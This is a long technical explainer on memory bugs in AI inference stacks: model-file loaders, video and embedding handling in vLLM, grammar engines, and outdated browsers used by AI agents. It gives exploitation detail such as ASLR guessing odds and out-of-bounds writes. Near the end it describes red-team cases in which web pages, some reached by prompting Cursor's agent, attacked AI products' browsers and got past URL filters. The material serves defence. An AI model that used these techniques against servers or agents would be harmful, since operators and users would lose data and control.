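In June 2025, before CVE-2026-33298, OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) described another flaw in llama.cpp, this one in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. The program converted the length of each token (a piece of text in the vocabulary) to a signed 32-bit integer before checking it. A very large length could become small or negative and pass the check, but the program then copied the token using the original length.

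A month later, OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) reported an integer overflow in the main function that reads GGUF files. The developers fixed it but missed some other calculations in the same source file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, one of these could still overflow, causing the loader to reserve too little memory and write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's data past the end of it.

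Build b8146 of llama.cpp fixed that too. Its release notes are titled "prevent integer overflows", nearly the same title as the 2024 commit. The listed changes cover the sizes of several internal objects, the lengths of strings and arrays, and negative tensor types.

Most of these fixes dealt with particular calculations, but a GGUF loader does so many calculations with numbers from the file that it's easy to miss one. A more general defence is to compare every length with the number of bytes left in the file, because a valid string or array can't be longer than that. A copy of the loader's source on the model-sharing site Hugging Face tracks the remaining bytes and rejects any read that would exceed them. It also limits the number of items in an array.

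Every other program that reads GGUF needs its own checks. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported in May that the project's Python reader had no upper limit on the number of dimensions, the same omission Talos had found in the C code. A malicious file can therefore make the reader use up the machine's memory, though it can't overflow a buffer in Python.

### Bleeding Llama

Ollama is a program that downloads and runs models on the user's own hardware. It has about 170,000 GitHub stars and over 100 million container image downloads, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). Other programs use a model by sending requests to Ollama's server, so one server may process the conversations of many people and agents at once.

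Cyera, a data security company, found that an attacker could read that server's memory by uploading a small GGUF file. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, has a critical score of 9.1. Its cause is much the same as Heartbleed's, since in both cases the program relied on a stated size that was larger than the data.

The faulty code performs quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Ollama can quantize a file that a user uploads. It first converts all the weights to 32-bit numbers, then to the format the user asked for. Ollama calculated the number of weights in a tensor by multiplying the dimensions given in the file, but it never checked the result against the amount of data that followed.

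In Cyera's demonstration, the file described a tensor of one million 16-bit weights (2 MB) but supplied only a fraction of them. After the conversion had read the real weights, it kept reading through the heap and treated the bytes there as more weights.

### How a Go program read past its buffer

Ollama is written mostly in Go, which normally prevents such reads. A Go slice stores its own length, and the program stops if an index is out of range. Cyera attributes the flaw to Go's `unsafe` package, which lets a programmer work with raw addresses and bypass these checks.

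The source code that Ollama published for version 0.9.0, before the fix, shows where this happened. The function first reads the tensor's data from the file into a slice. This step is safe, because if the file ends early, the slice is simply shorter. For 32-bit weights, the next step looks roughly like this:

```go
data, _ := io.ReadAll(section)            // only the bytes that exist
start := (*float32)(unsafe.Pointer(&data[0]))
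weights := unsafe.Slice(start, declared)  // length calculated from the file
```

`unsafe.Slice` makes a new slice from an address and a length without comparing the length to the size of the original buffer. Go still checks every index into the new slice, but only against that length, so if the length is too large, a read far outside the buffer passes the check.

For other number types, the function passes the data and the element count to a converter instead. For 16-bit weights, the converter calls a C function in ggml with the same count. Cyera's demonstration used 16-bit weights, so its out-of-bounds read happened in C. The Go code caused both problems, since it could have compared the count with the true length of `data` before either step but didn't.

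### How the leaked bytes left the server

Ollama wrote the converted numbers, including the leaked bytes, to disk as the weights of the new model. Converting from 16 to 32 bits loses no information, so the leaked bytes could be recovered. Most quantized formats round the numbers, which would have made the bytes unreadable.

Ollama can also upload a model to a registry, a server that stores models. It didn't check whether the model's name contained the address of another server, so an attacker could have the new model sent to their own machine and recover the memory contents from its weights. The attack took three requests, none of which required a password.

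Cyera recovered users' prompts, the system prompts (standing instructions) of other models, and environment variables, where many programs keep their access keys. The danger is greater if a coding agent uses the server, because the source code and files the agent opens also pass through Ollama's memory.

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, but sources differ on why. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the default is to accept connections only from the same machine, but many administrators choose the wider setting described in the documentation.

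The estimate counts exposed servers, not victims, and some of those servers may already have had the fix. When the record appeared, CISA's assessment listed no known exploitation. A few days later, the forecasting system EPSS put the chance of an attack within 30 days at about 0.1%, despite the critical score. But an attack would use Ollama's normal functions, so a server's owner might not notice it. Cyera's separate advisory recommends replacing the access keys stored on any server that was open to the internet.

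### Sixty-eight days between fix and disclosure

Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. Ollama's developers acknowledged it and shared a fix on 25 February, which they included in version 0.17.1. According to GCVE, the new code checks that each tensor's offset and size stay within the file, then checks the data's length again just before the quantizer's unsafe step.

Publishing the warning took much longer than writing the fix. Ollama asked Cyera's researcher to apply for a CVE number independently. The researcher replied that users wouldn't know the update was urgent unless Ollama labelled it as a security fix, and applied to MITRE on 2 March. After nearly eight weeks without a number from MITRE, the researcher applied to Echo, another organisation that can assign them, and received one two days later. GCVE dates the published record to 4 May, 68 days after the fix became public.

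This order of events helps attackers, because anyone who read Ollama's code changes in March or April could see which check had been missing, while most administrators had no particular reason to update.

Meanwhile another researcher, Jeremy Brown, had used AI tools to find what appears to be the same flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, notified Ollama of Brown's report on 9 February. On 22 April it published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) under a separate number, CVE-2026-5757. The note describes the same unchecked element count, the same use of `unsafe.Slice` and the same use of the registry to send out leaked data. It also mentions out-of-bounds writes, which the record for CVE-2026-7482 does not. The center wrote that it had been unable to reach Ollama and that no patch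 was available, although the fix for Cyera's report had been public for eight weeks.

Ollama's other GGUF code also had unchecked numbers. *CVE-2026-65315* (INCIBE, July 2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a file of less than 1 KB that could crash the whole server. Ollama allocated memory using string lengths and counts from the file without checking them against the file's size. Go's protections were still in force here, so the program ran out of memory or stopped with an error, and no data leaked.

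### A flaw in a tokenizer file

A model's tokenizer data often comes in a separate file, and Google's SentencePiece had a flaw in how it loaded such files. *Broken Tokens* (CVE Reports, 2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-1260, with a severity score of 8.5.

The bug was in how SentencePiece passed text to the function that builds its lookup table. SentencePiece stored some entries as an address and a length, without the zero byte that conventionally ends a C string, but passed only the addresses. The function therefore read each entry until it found a zero byte. With a malicious file, it could read past the end of an entry into neighbouring memory, which could crash the program, leak data or possibly let the attacker run code. Version 0.2.1 passes the lengths as well.

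### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors is a format for model weights that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle files, which can run code as they load. A safetensors file contains a short JSON description of the tensors, followed by the raw weights. It has no place for instructions, so a correct loader never runs anything from it. PyTorch also lists a 100 MB limit on the description, which stops a malformed file from using up memory during parsing.

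In 2023 Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the main safetensors library, which is written in Rust. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity, and nine of them concern data validation. The most notable was that the library did not properly check whether the description matched the amount of data after it. Someone could append other content to make a file that was valid both as safetensors and as, say, a ZIP archive or another model format. Two programs could then load different models from the same file. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the developers fixed this, and the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

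The audit doesn't cover other programs that read the format. The C++ reader safetensors-cpp multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, much as llama.cpp had. Hugging Face's *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a file that passes all the reader's checks and then causes a heap overflow in any application that uses the dimensions to decide how much memory to allocate. The Rust library rejects the file because it multiplies with a function that reports an overflow instead of wrapping around.

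Choosing safetensors over GGUF does not by itself prevent memory bugs, because both formats store weights as plain data. Protection comes from a loader that checks every number. Those checks cover only the weights, and a model with safetensors weights may still include a SentencePiece tokenizer file.

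## How can an image, a video or an embedding in a request corrupt memory?

The administrator of an inference engine chooses which model file to load, but anyone who can send a request controls the request's contents. Many models now accept images and video as well as text. The engine has to decode the images and video before the model can use them, usually with third-party native libraries.

vLLM is an inference engine that companies run on servers to answer many requests at once. Its developers write much of it in Python, and two serious memory bugs in it were reachable through a few lines of ordinary Python. One was in a video decoder that came inside another package. The other appeared when PyTorch, the tensor library vLLM depends on, stopped checking a certain kind of input.

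### An address in an error message

The first case, CVE-2026-22778, became public on 2 February 2026 and combines two flaws. One of them leaks a memory address without requiring an invalid memory access.

vLLM opens images with PIL, a common Python imaging library. If the data isn't a valid image, PIL raises an error that names the object it tried to read. Here the object was a block of bytes with no file name, and Python describes such an object by its type and its address. The message looked like this, with an invented address:

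```
cannot identify image file <_io.BytesIO object at 0x7f3a5c1e2b40>
```

The number at the end is the object's address on the heap. vLLM sent this message back to whoever had made the request, so an attacker could learn a heap address by sending a broken image. According to *CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the database of the security company Miggo, several of vLLM's request handlers returned raw error text in this way. The leak made ASLR, which relies on keeping addresses secret, much less effective on that server.

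### A large plane in a small buffer

The other flaw was in the code that handles video. A request to vLLM can contain a video's URL instead of the video itself. vLLM downloads the file and passes it to OpenCV, a computer-vision library, which passes it to its bundled copy of the media library FFmpeg. FFmpeg selects a decoder based on the frame format specified in the file, so whoever made the file controls which decoder runs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces vLLM's advisory, describes a video whose frames are in JPEG2000, a still-image format that is rare in web video.

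Decoders often store a colour picture as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. People see less detail in colour than in brightness, so the colour planes often have half the width and half the height, which makes each a quarter of the size. A JPEG2000 file can also contain a channel definition, a short table that assigns the file's channels to these planes. FFmpeg's decoder followed the table even when it sent the brightness data to a buffer meant for colour. For a frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at one byte per pixel, the sizes would be:

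```
brightness data      640 * 480  =  307,200 bytes
colour buffer        320 * 240  =   76,800 bytes
written past the end               230,400 bytes
```

Each size is correct for its own plane, but the decoder didn't compare the two before writing. None of this arithmetic overflows, unlike the calculations in llama.cpp's model loader.

According to OSV, the extra bytes can overwrite a pointer to a function that the program calls later. To exploit this, an attacker has to know where useful code is in memory, and could learn most of that from the leaked address.

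The decoder's overflow already had its own record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), which is dated 9 September 2025 and lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. The overflow had therefore been public for nearly five months when vLLM's advisory appeared. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* confirms that the vLLM attack depends on it.

### From four billion guesses to eight

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. Four billion is roughly 2³² and 8 is 2³, so the error message revealed about 29 of 32 unpredictable bits.

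The leaked address belongs to a data object, but the attacker needs the address of code in a library. According to the advisory, the two are a roughly constant distance apart, so knowing the object's address leaves only a few possible addresses for the code.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance that all of the first n attempts fail is (7/8)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

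```
1 - (7/8)^n          for n = 8:   1 - 0.344  =  0.656
```

Eight attempts succeed about 66% of the time. They don't reach 100%, because the attacker may guess wrong every time.

A wrong guess would usually crash the server, but many administrators run servers under a supervisor, a program that restarts them after a crash. The new process gets a new random layout, so the attacker has to send another broken image, obtain a new address and guess again at the same odds. If the server restarts automatically in this way, it is fair to treat the attempts as independent.

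It would be wrong if the layout stayed the same. Some servers create their worker processes by copying a parent process, and each copy inherits the parent's layout. If only the worker crashes and the parent makes another copy, an attacker can cross off each wrong guess:

| Attempts | New layout each time | Same layout each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 66% | 100% |
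| 16 | 88% | 100% |

If nothing restarts the server, the attacker gets one guess, and the other seven times out of eight the result is only an outage.

A large model can take minutes to load. If each attempt takes five minutes and the layout changes each time, an attacker with the leak needs 40 minutes on average. At odds of one in 4 billion, the average would be about 38,000 years. Eight crashes in 40 minutes should attract an administrator's attention, but the supervisor may restart the server before anyone looks.

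The figure of 8 candidates comes from the advisory's test, and other builds may leave more or fewer. The 66% covers only the address. Whether the overflow reaches anything useful depends on the build and the allocator.

### Which servers were exposed

The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1. Only servers running a model that accepts video were vulnerable. Every other installation had the faulty decoder on disk, but outsiders couldn't reach it.

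A default installation of vLLM doesn't ask for a password or key. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reports that setting a key didn't protect the server, because one of the routes that accept video processed the request before checking the key. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Red Hat rated it critical because the server fetches and decodes the file without any action by a user, and found no workaround that met its standards for ease of use and stability.

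NVD classifies the flaw only as insertion of sensitive information into a log file, which describes the leak. GitLab also lists a heap-based buffer overflow. A search of NVD for memory bugs by weakness type would therefore miss this flaw, one of the most serious in any inference engine.

### Repairing a bundled decoder

Version 0.14.1 of vLLM fixed both flaws. According to Miggo, the developers stopped the leak and moved to an OpenCV package with a patched FFmpeg. Either change alone would have made this attack harder, but a malicious video could still have crashed the server if FFmpeg had stayed unpatched. If the leak had remained, attackers could have used it to bypass ASLR when exploiting the next overflow in any native library.

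Updating the operating system wouldn't have fixed the decoder in vLLM, because OpenCV's Python package used its own copy of FFmpeg, much as igraph's installer did with libxml2. Some Ubuntu users also had no patch to install. By October 2025, Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) listed a patched FFmpeg for 24.04 but not for 22.04, 20.04 or 18.04, where the maintainers judged the change too intrusive.

A bundled copy's version number isn't enough to determine whether it is safe, either. Ubuntu applied its patch to FFmpeg 6.1.1, which would look vulnerable by version number alone because it is older than 8.0.

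Replacing the OpenCV package, which had a critical flaw, made vLLM crash on machines set up for FIPS, a US government standard for cryptography. The newer package also contains a copy of the encryption library OpenSSL, which fails a self-test at startup on those machines.

In April 2026 the GitHub user rdwj (2026), in *[CI/Build] Make opencv-python-headless an optional dependency*, proposed that vLLM install OpenCV only for people who ask for video support, arguing that most vLLM users work with text and never decode a video. vLLM had just switched to a different video library, PyAV, but then made PyAV optional because of its licence, so it still needed OpenCV. The proposal was still open in late May.

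Removing an unused decoder is a good defence because it also removes the flaws that nobody has found yet. The same applies within FFmpeg, which supports many formats, some of them obscure. A service that accepts only two or three common video formats could use an FFmpeg build with just those decoders, and a JPEG2000 video would then produce an error.

### Sending a model numbers instead of words

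A language model first converts each token in a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. vLLM can let a client skip this step and send the prompt embeddings directly, as a saved PyTorch tensor.

CVE-2025-62164, which two researchers from the AXION Security Research Team reported, was a memory bug in how vLLM loaded that tensor. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025) includes the faulty function. In simplified form, it did this:

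```python
tensor = torch.load(data, weights_only=True)
assert tensor.dtype in (float32, bfloat16, float16)
tensor = tensor.to_dense()
```

The code guards against some hostile input. The `weights_only` setting stops the file from running code as it loads, which a pickle file can otherwise do, and the second line rejects tensors with the wrong type of number. However, a tensor can pass both checks and still give false positions for its numbers.

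### A sparse tensor with an invalid index

An ordinary, or dense, tensor stores every number in order, including zeros. A sparse tensor stores only the non-zero numbers and their positions. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.sparse* (2017) gives the example of a 10,000 by 10,000 tensor with 100,000 non-zero entries, which takes up 400 MB as a dense tensor and 2 MB as a sparse one.

Here is a much smaller sparse tensor, adapted from another example on that page. It has two rows and three columns, and the position of its last entry is wrong:

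```
size      2 rows, 3 columns

row       0    1    1
column    2    0    9      <- valid columns are 0, 1 and 2
value     3    4    5
```

To make this dense, a program reserves a buffer with six places, numbered 0 to 5, and fills it with zeros. It then copies each value to place row × 3 + column. The 3 correctly goes to place 2 and the 4 to place 3, but the 5 goes to place 1 × 3 + 9 = 12, which is outside the buffer. With four bytes per number, the buffer is 24 bytes long, and the program writes the 5 at a point 24 bytes past its end. A negative index can cause a write before the start of the buffer.

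A false index gives an attacker more precision than the JPEG2000 overflow. In that overflow, the video decoder overwrites everything between the end of the buffer and the last byte it copies, which may crash the program before the attack has any effect. A false index skips that memory and changes one location the attacker chooses. MITRE's catalogue calls this kind of bug a write-what-where condition, and OSV lists it among the weakness types for this flaw.

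The attacker still has to know which memory location is worth changing. According to OSV, a crash is certain and code execution is possible. Its severity score of 8.8 is based on code execution.

Sources also disagree about who could carry out the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the flaw as needing no authentication, but scores it as if the attacker needed some basic access. The description is more accurate for a server with vLLM's default settings.

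### Why PyTorch didn't check the index

PyTorch can check whether a sparse tensor's indices fit its size, but this check is off by default. The first vLLM advisory attributes the default to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, but a later advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), dates it to roughly version 2.0 and gives speed as the reason.

The two dates seem to refer to different operations, creating a sparse tensor and loading a saved one. PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, from the version 2.2 documentation, already lists the checks as disabled by default when a program creates a sparse tensor. In the version 2.8.0 release notes, PyTorch announced that it would now also skip the check when loading sparse tensors from storage. Before that release, a malformed file would apparently have failed to load even though the general default was off.

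The announcement is a single line under "Performance", far below a long section on changes that could break existing programs. This placement makes sense for PyTorch, because a program that loads valid tensors gets the same results faster. Most people load tensors that they or their colleagues saved, and checking every position in a large tensor takes time. But vLLM was loading tensors from strangers, so the check had been a security measure there.

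A loading function that was safe with PyTorch 2.7 could therefore have gained a memory bug when the developer upgraded to 2.8. The function's code wouldn't have changed, so reviewing the developer's changes wouldn't have revealed the bug.

### A fix that left the bug in place

NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* lists versions 0.10.2 up to 0.11.1 as affected. Version 0.11.1 contained the patch, which made prompt embeddings an optional feature, off by default. This protected most servers, because most never used the feature. But the patch didn't add the missing check, so turning the feature on in version 0.11.1 or 0.12.0 brought the bug back.

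vLLM's developers acknowledged this on 8 January 2026, in an advisory that called the first fix "not sufficient". Version 0.13.0 checks that every index is within the tensor's bounds.

The incomplete fix got its own CVE number, CVE-2026-56340, on 20 June, more than five months later. Until then, anyone who relied only on CVE records would have read that version 0.11.1 solved the problem. NVD received the new record from VulnCheck, a security company.

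The new record still mentions possible memory corruption, but analysts at NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, scored only the loss of availability. The result was 7.5, compared with 8.8 for the original flaw. The code with the feature turned on was missing the same check as before, so the lower score reflects a different judgement about what an attacker could achieve and is no reason to think the bug had become milder.

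The check was awkward to add properly because PyTorch's switch for it applies to the whole process, and a server handles several requests at once. Suppose request A turns the check on and starts loading a tensor, then request B does the same. If A finishes first, it switches the check back off while B is still loading, and B's tensor goes through unchecked. The documentation for vLLM's loading functions describes this problem and requires developers to use a thread-safe wrapper.

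The same functions also limit how much memory a tensor can use. Converting a sparse tensor with valid positions to dense form doesn't write out of bounds, but it may still make the server run out of memory. A file of a few hundred bytes can declare a tensor with a million rows and a million columns, which would take 4 TB in dense form at four bytes per number.

### Relying on another library's defaults

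PyTorch's *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* shows how to turn the check on for a section of a program or for a single new tensor. A program that accepts tensors from outside should turn it on explicitly, even if the installed version of PyTorch already checks them by default, so that a later change to the default can't turn the check off.

A test also helps if it uses malformed input. Tests with valid embeddings would have passed under both PyTorch 2.7 and 2.8, since the change affected only malformed ones. A test that loads the small tensor above and expects an error should have started failing with the upgrade to 2.8, before any server ran it.

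## How can a model's tool call reach a memory bug?

An attacker who sends a malformed video to vLLM deals with the server directly. With a tool call, a model stands between the attacker's text and the tool. Four kinds of data can reach native code along the way:

| What reaches native code | Closest documented case | The model's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that the model wrote | A malformed tool call stopped llama.cpp's server, without corrupting memory | Wrote the call |
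| The schema that describes a tool | A date pattern in a tool's schema crashed the same server | None, because the crash came before it ran |
| Content that a tool fetched | Hostile web pages took over browsers belonging to several AI products | Opened the page, in some of the tests |
| Code that the model wrote | Model-written code exploited an outdated copy of Chrome's script engine | Wrote the code, which a researcher ran |

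Researchers have attacked working AI products through a memory bug only by using fetched content. It is fairly safe to infer that an argument written by a model could also corrupt memory, because a C function handles a bad argument the same way no matter who wrote it.

### A path that is too long for its buffer

Suppose an agent written in C has a tool that opens files. The model receives a schema, a description of the tool's arguments, which limits the path to 200 characters:

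```json
"path": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
```

The handler, the function that carries out the call, copies the path into a buffer of 256 bytes. The programmer thought this left plenty of room:

```c
char path[256];
strcpy(path, arg);     /* copies everything up to the zero byte */
```

But the schema counts characters and the buffer holds bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an English letter takes one byte, most Chinese characters take three and a simple emoji takes four. The closing zero byte takes one more:

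```
200 English letters       200 * 1 + 1  =  201 bytes    fits
200 Chinese characters    200 * 3 + 1  =  601 bytes    345 too many
200 emoji                 200 * 4 + 1  =  801 bytes    545 too many
```

A path of 86 Chinese characters takes 259 bytes, so someone with long folder names could accidentally trigger the overflow and crash the agent by asking for an ordinary file.

The repair is to count bytes and compare them with the size of the buffer:

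```c
size_t n = strlen(arg);            /* bytes, not characters     */
if (n >= sizeof path)              /* the zero byte needs room  */
    return tool_error("path is too long");
memcpy(path, arg, n + 1);
```

The limit now comes from the buffer's size, so it stays correct if somebody changes the 256. Cutting the path to fit would also prevent the overflow, but a shortened path may name a different file, which is dangerous in a tool that deletes or overwrites files.

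llama.cpp's server had a real flaw of a similar kind. NVD's *CVE-2026-21869* describes a field in its requests, `n_discard`, that the server read from JSON without checking that it wasn't negative. A negative value reversed a range of positions once the model's context filled up, and the server wrote outside its buffer. The record lists a crash and possibly code execution as the result, and gives no fix at the time of publication. The program that calls the server sets this field, however, so the case shows what a well-formed JSON number can do to native code and not what a model has done.

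Models have also stopped the same server by triggering an exception, a controlled error that leaves memory intact. Until June 2025, llama.cpp's parser raised one when a model wrote something that looked like a tool call but wasn't valid. No other code handled the exception, so the program ended, and users lost the server just as they would if a memory bug had crashed it. The fix, which appears in a commit history on the code host GitLink (2025), returns the invalid call as ordinary text.

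A later rewrite of the parser brought back a milder version of the problem. *UPSTREAM PR #20660*, loci-dev's copy of a proposed llama.cpp fix, reports that the new parser raised no error on a malformed call while the text was still arriving, but raised one when the same text was complete. The client never received the signal that the response had finished.

### Why a valid argument can still overflow a buffer

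Many runtimes validate a tool call against its schema before running it. In the example above, the validator would accept 200 emoji because the schema allows them. JSON Schema, the usual language for these schemas, has no keyword for a string's length in bytes. The developer could lower the limit to 63 characters, which take at most 253 bytes including the zero byte. That works as long as the validator runs before every call and nobody shrinks the buffer, but the C compiler checks neither condition.

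A schema can't express some limits. Suppose a tool takes a starting position and a number of bytes, then reads that part of a file. Standard JSON Schema can set a maximum for each number but not for their sum, and the schema's author doesn't know the file's size, so only the handler can check that the read stays within the file.

Constrained decoding enforces the format earlier, while the model is writing. The inference engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next. Before the model picks each token, the engine rules out any that would break the grammar, so the model can't leave out a bracket or put a word where a number belongs. But the grammar comes from the same schema, so it permits the same 200 emoji.

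The grammar can also be wrong. llama.cpp's *grammar : fix JSON Schema for string regex with top-level alt* describes a bug that affected strings limited to a fixed set of values. The generated grammar put an opening quotation mark only before the first value and a closing one only after the last, so the model had to write invalid JSON whichever value it chose.

Providers don't all enforce the same rules, either. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, recommends using a model service's built-in tool-calling interface rather than a home-made one, because the service does some basic validation, such as refusing tools that aren't available. The study adds that this validation may differ between models, so the agent needs its own. A developer who switches models could lose a check without changing the agent's code.

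### Crashes in the grammar engine

The code that turns a schema into a grammar is often native, and it has had a series of flaws. One appeared in normal use in March 2026. Some people were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a model on llama.cpp's server, and had connected Claude Code to tools for the note-taking service Notion. The schemas for these tools used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to validate dates, and the server crashed when it received these schemas.

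The GitHub user XciD (2026), in *fix*, traced the crash to notation that groups part of a pattern and starts with a question mark. llama.cpp's converter didn't recognise the notation and took the question mark to mean that the previous item was optional. It then looked up that item in a list that was still empty. C++ doesn't define the result of reading the last item of an empty list, and here the program read an invalid address and crashed. The project merged a fix the same day.

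The model did not cause this crash, because the server compiles the grammar before the model writes anything. The risk depends on who wrote the schema. Agents often load tools from outside servers, and each tool's author writes its schema. A hostile author could presumably include a pattern that crashes the inference engine, which on a shared server would interrupt other users' work too. Nobody seems to have documented such an attack.

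Most of the other flaws in grammar engines come from recursion, where a function calls itself to handle a nested structure. Each call takes up more of the stack, and a deep enough structure exhausts it. XGrammar had no limit on depth. According to Safety's *PyPI* entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-25048, exhausting the stack takes about 30,000 nested parentheses. OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) dates the record to 5 March 2026 and lists version 0.1.32 as the fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-25048* lists no practical workaround for people who can't update.

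XGrammar has also had two flaws that could take down a server without any invalid memory access, so rewriting it in Rust would not have fixed them. OSV's *CVE-2025-58446* (2025) describes a version that took so long to process grammars of more than 100,000 characters that an attacker could use them to keep a model provider's servers busy. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Xgrammar package* describes a cache of compiled grammars that had no maximum size, so many small requests with different schemas would eventually fill the machine's memory.

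Running out of stack space usually only causes a crash, because the operating system leaves an inaccessible region at the end of the stack. A stack-based buffer overflow is more dangerous because it may overwrite a return address. OSV's *CVE-2026-2069* (2026) reports a stack-based buffer overflow in the function that advances llama.cpp's grammar, but its severity rating lists only a slight loss of availability. The following month, the developers fixed endless recursion in that function, according to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8467*. The record may therefore mislabel stack exhaustion as a buffer overflow, although it cites a different patch.

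The two sources also differ on who could cause a crash. The record lists its flaw as a local attack, but the release notes show the recursion bug crashing the server through an ordinary web request that contained a short grammar. The developers replaced the recursion with a loop that tracks the states it has visited. They also limited repetition, because nested repeats multiply. A rule that allows up to 99 copies of something that itself allows up to 99 copies can expand to 9,801 copies.

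llama.cpp's converter needed further repairs after March. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-17500* (2026), from July, reports a null pointer in the very function that had crashed on the date patterns. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-17501* (2026) reports unlimited recursion elsewhere in the same file. Both describe the flaws as open to remote attack, with fixes still waiting for approval. Intruder lists an earlier case of unlimited recursion in this file, and as far back as 2024 llama.cpp's *Fix memory bug in grammar parser* told anyone with a public server to upgrade, because a missing quotation mark could crash the parser.

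An agent usually lets the model write freely until it starts a tool call, so llama.cpp also has a "lazy" grammar that takes effect only when a trigger word appears. In November 2025, marek-hradil (2025) reported in *fix : Dangling pointer for non-empty trigger words in lazy grammar construction* that the code kept the address of data about these words after the data was no longer valid. This is a temporal error, like a use-after-free.

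A model's output can also conflict with the grammar that constrains it. In *tool_choice*, a user of vLLM 0.24.0 reports that forcing the model GLM-5.2 to call a tool made XGrammar crash or hang. The user suspects that the model was trying to write a special reasoning token that the tool-call grammar didn't include. Letting the model choose whether to call a tool avoided the problem.

None of these reports shows an attacker running code through a grammar engine. On present evidence, the main risk is an outage.

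### Web pages that attack the agent's browser

The evidence for harm from fetched content is much stronger. Agents often open pages in a real browser because many pages show little until their scripts run. A browser contains a script engine, a PDF reader and dozens of media decoders, nearly all native code. Chrome's developers fixed over 1,600 vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025, according to figures from Google's Project Zero cited in *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (Li and Wang, 2026).

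On a laptop, Chrome updates itself and confines each page to a sandbox. Li and Wang of Tencent's Xuanwu Lab found that Chrome on AI companies' servers often lacked both protections. Some teams stay on an old version because a new one might display pages differently. The sandbox relies on Linux features that are often unavailable in containers, and Chrome won't start without them, so developers turn the sandbox off.

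The white paper describes attacks on four products. In each, the testers got an outdated browser to open their own page and exploited flaws that Google had already fixed. They took control of the server in three cases, where the browsers were Chrome 120, 121 and 122, released in late 2023 and early 2024. The sandbox was off in two of these cases. In the fourth case, the sandbox was apparently on and stopped the testers from reading local files, but they could still make the browser contact an internal service that holds the cloud machine's settings.

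The companies had tried to control which pages their browsers opened. One allowed only trusted sites, but a search engine on its list forwarded visitors to any address in the link. Another removed script tags from pages, but pages can run scripts in other ways. A third product refused to open the testers' address, but its background indexer fetched it three days later. The indexer collected addresses from old queries, so it could open the page without a model requesting it.

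Li and Wang estimate that the products they found vulnerable have over a billion users in total. They gave the products the web addresses directly, which is easier than luring an agent to a page during someone else's task. But agents routinely follow search results and links, so luring one is not much harder.

Desktop agents can have outdated browsers too. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf, which have built-in coding agents, are modified copies of Microsoft's VS Code. VS Code runs on Electron, a toolkit that contains Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. According to OX Security's *The curse of the fork when patching is not trivial*, in 2025 both editors used Chromium versions six major releases behind the current one, while VS Code itself was up to date.

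OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* tested one published flaw, an integer overflow in V8, Chrome's script engine. In the attack, a link opens Cursor and gives its agent a prompt to visit a page in the editor's built-in browser, and the page triggers the flaw. Because the harmful code is on the page, a filter that scans the prompt won't find it. The page crashed the latest versions of Cursor and Windsurf and old versions of VS Code, but not the current version of VS Code.

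OX demonstrated only a crash, though it argues that the same corruption could let an attacker run code. Its headline figure of 94 vulnerabilities counts the flaws published since the editors' last Chromium update in March 2025. OX tested one of them, and some of the others may be impossible to reach from inside an editor. Cursor replied that users crashing their own program was out of scope, which underrates the problem because a stranger can write the link. Windsurf had not replied when OX published. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) reports that later that October, Windsurf's release notes listed a newer base, while the notes for Cursor 2.0 mentioned no browser upgrade.

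An outdated browser may be more dangerous now than it used to be. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that in early 2026 an AI system found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome's code for over 13 years. Although each such discovery protects people who update, attackers also learn from it what to look for in copies that nobody updates.

A web page can also take over an agent without any memory bug. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* describes how pages open in Cursor's cloud agent could run code through a control service in the same container, because the service required no password. Even the newest version of Chromium would not have prevented this. Cursor fixed it in March 2026 by adding authentication.

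If an agent uses a local model, even plain text passes through native code, because the tokenizer has to split it first. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a heap overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer, where a mix-up between signed and unsigned numbers defeated a size check. *unicode*, a llama.cpp commit for the Qwen2 family of models, reports that about 43,000 copies of the letter A were enough to exhaust the stack. An agent could pick up such text from a web page or a log file, but both reports cover only the tokenizer, not an attack on an agent.

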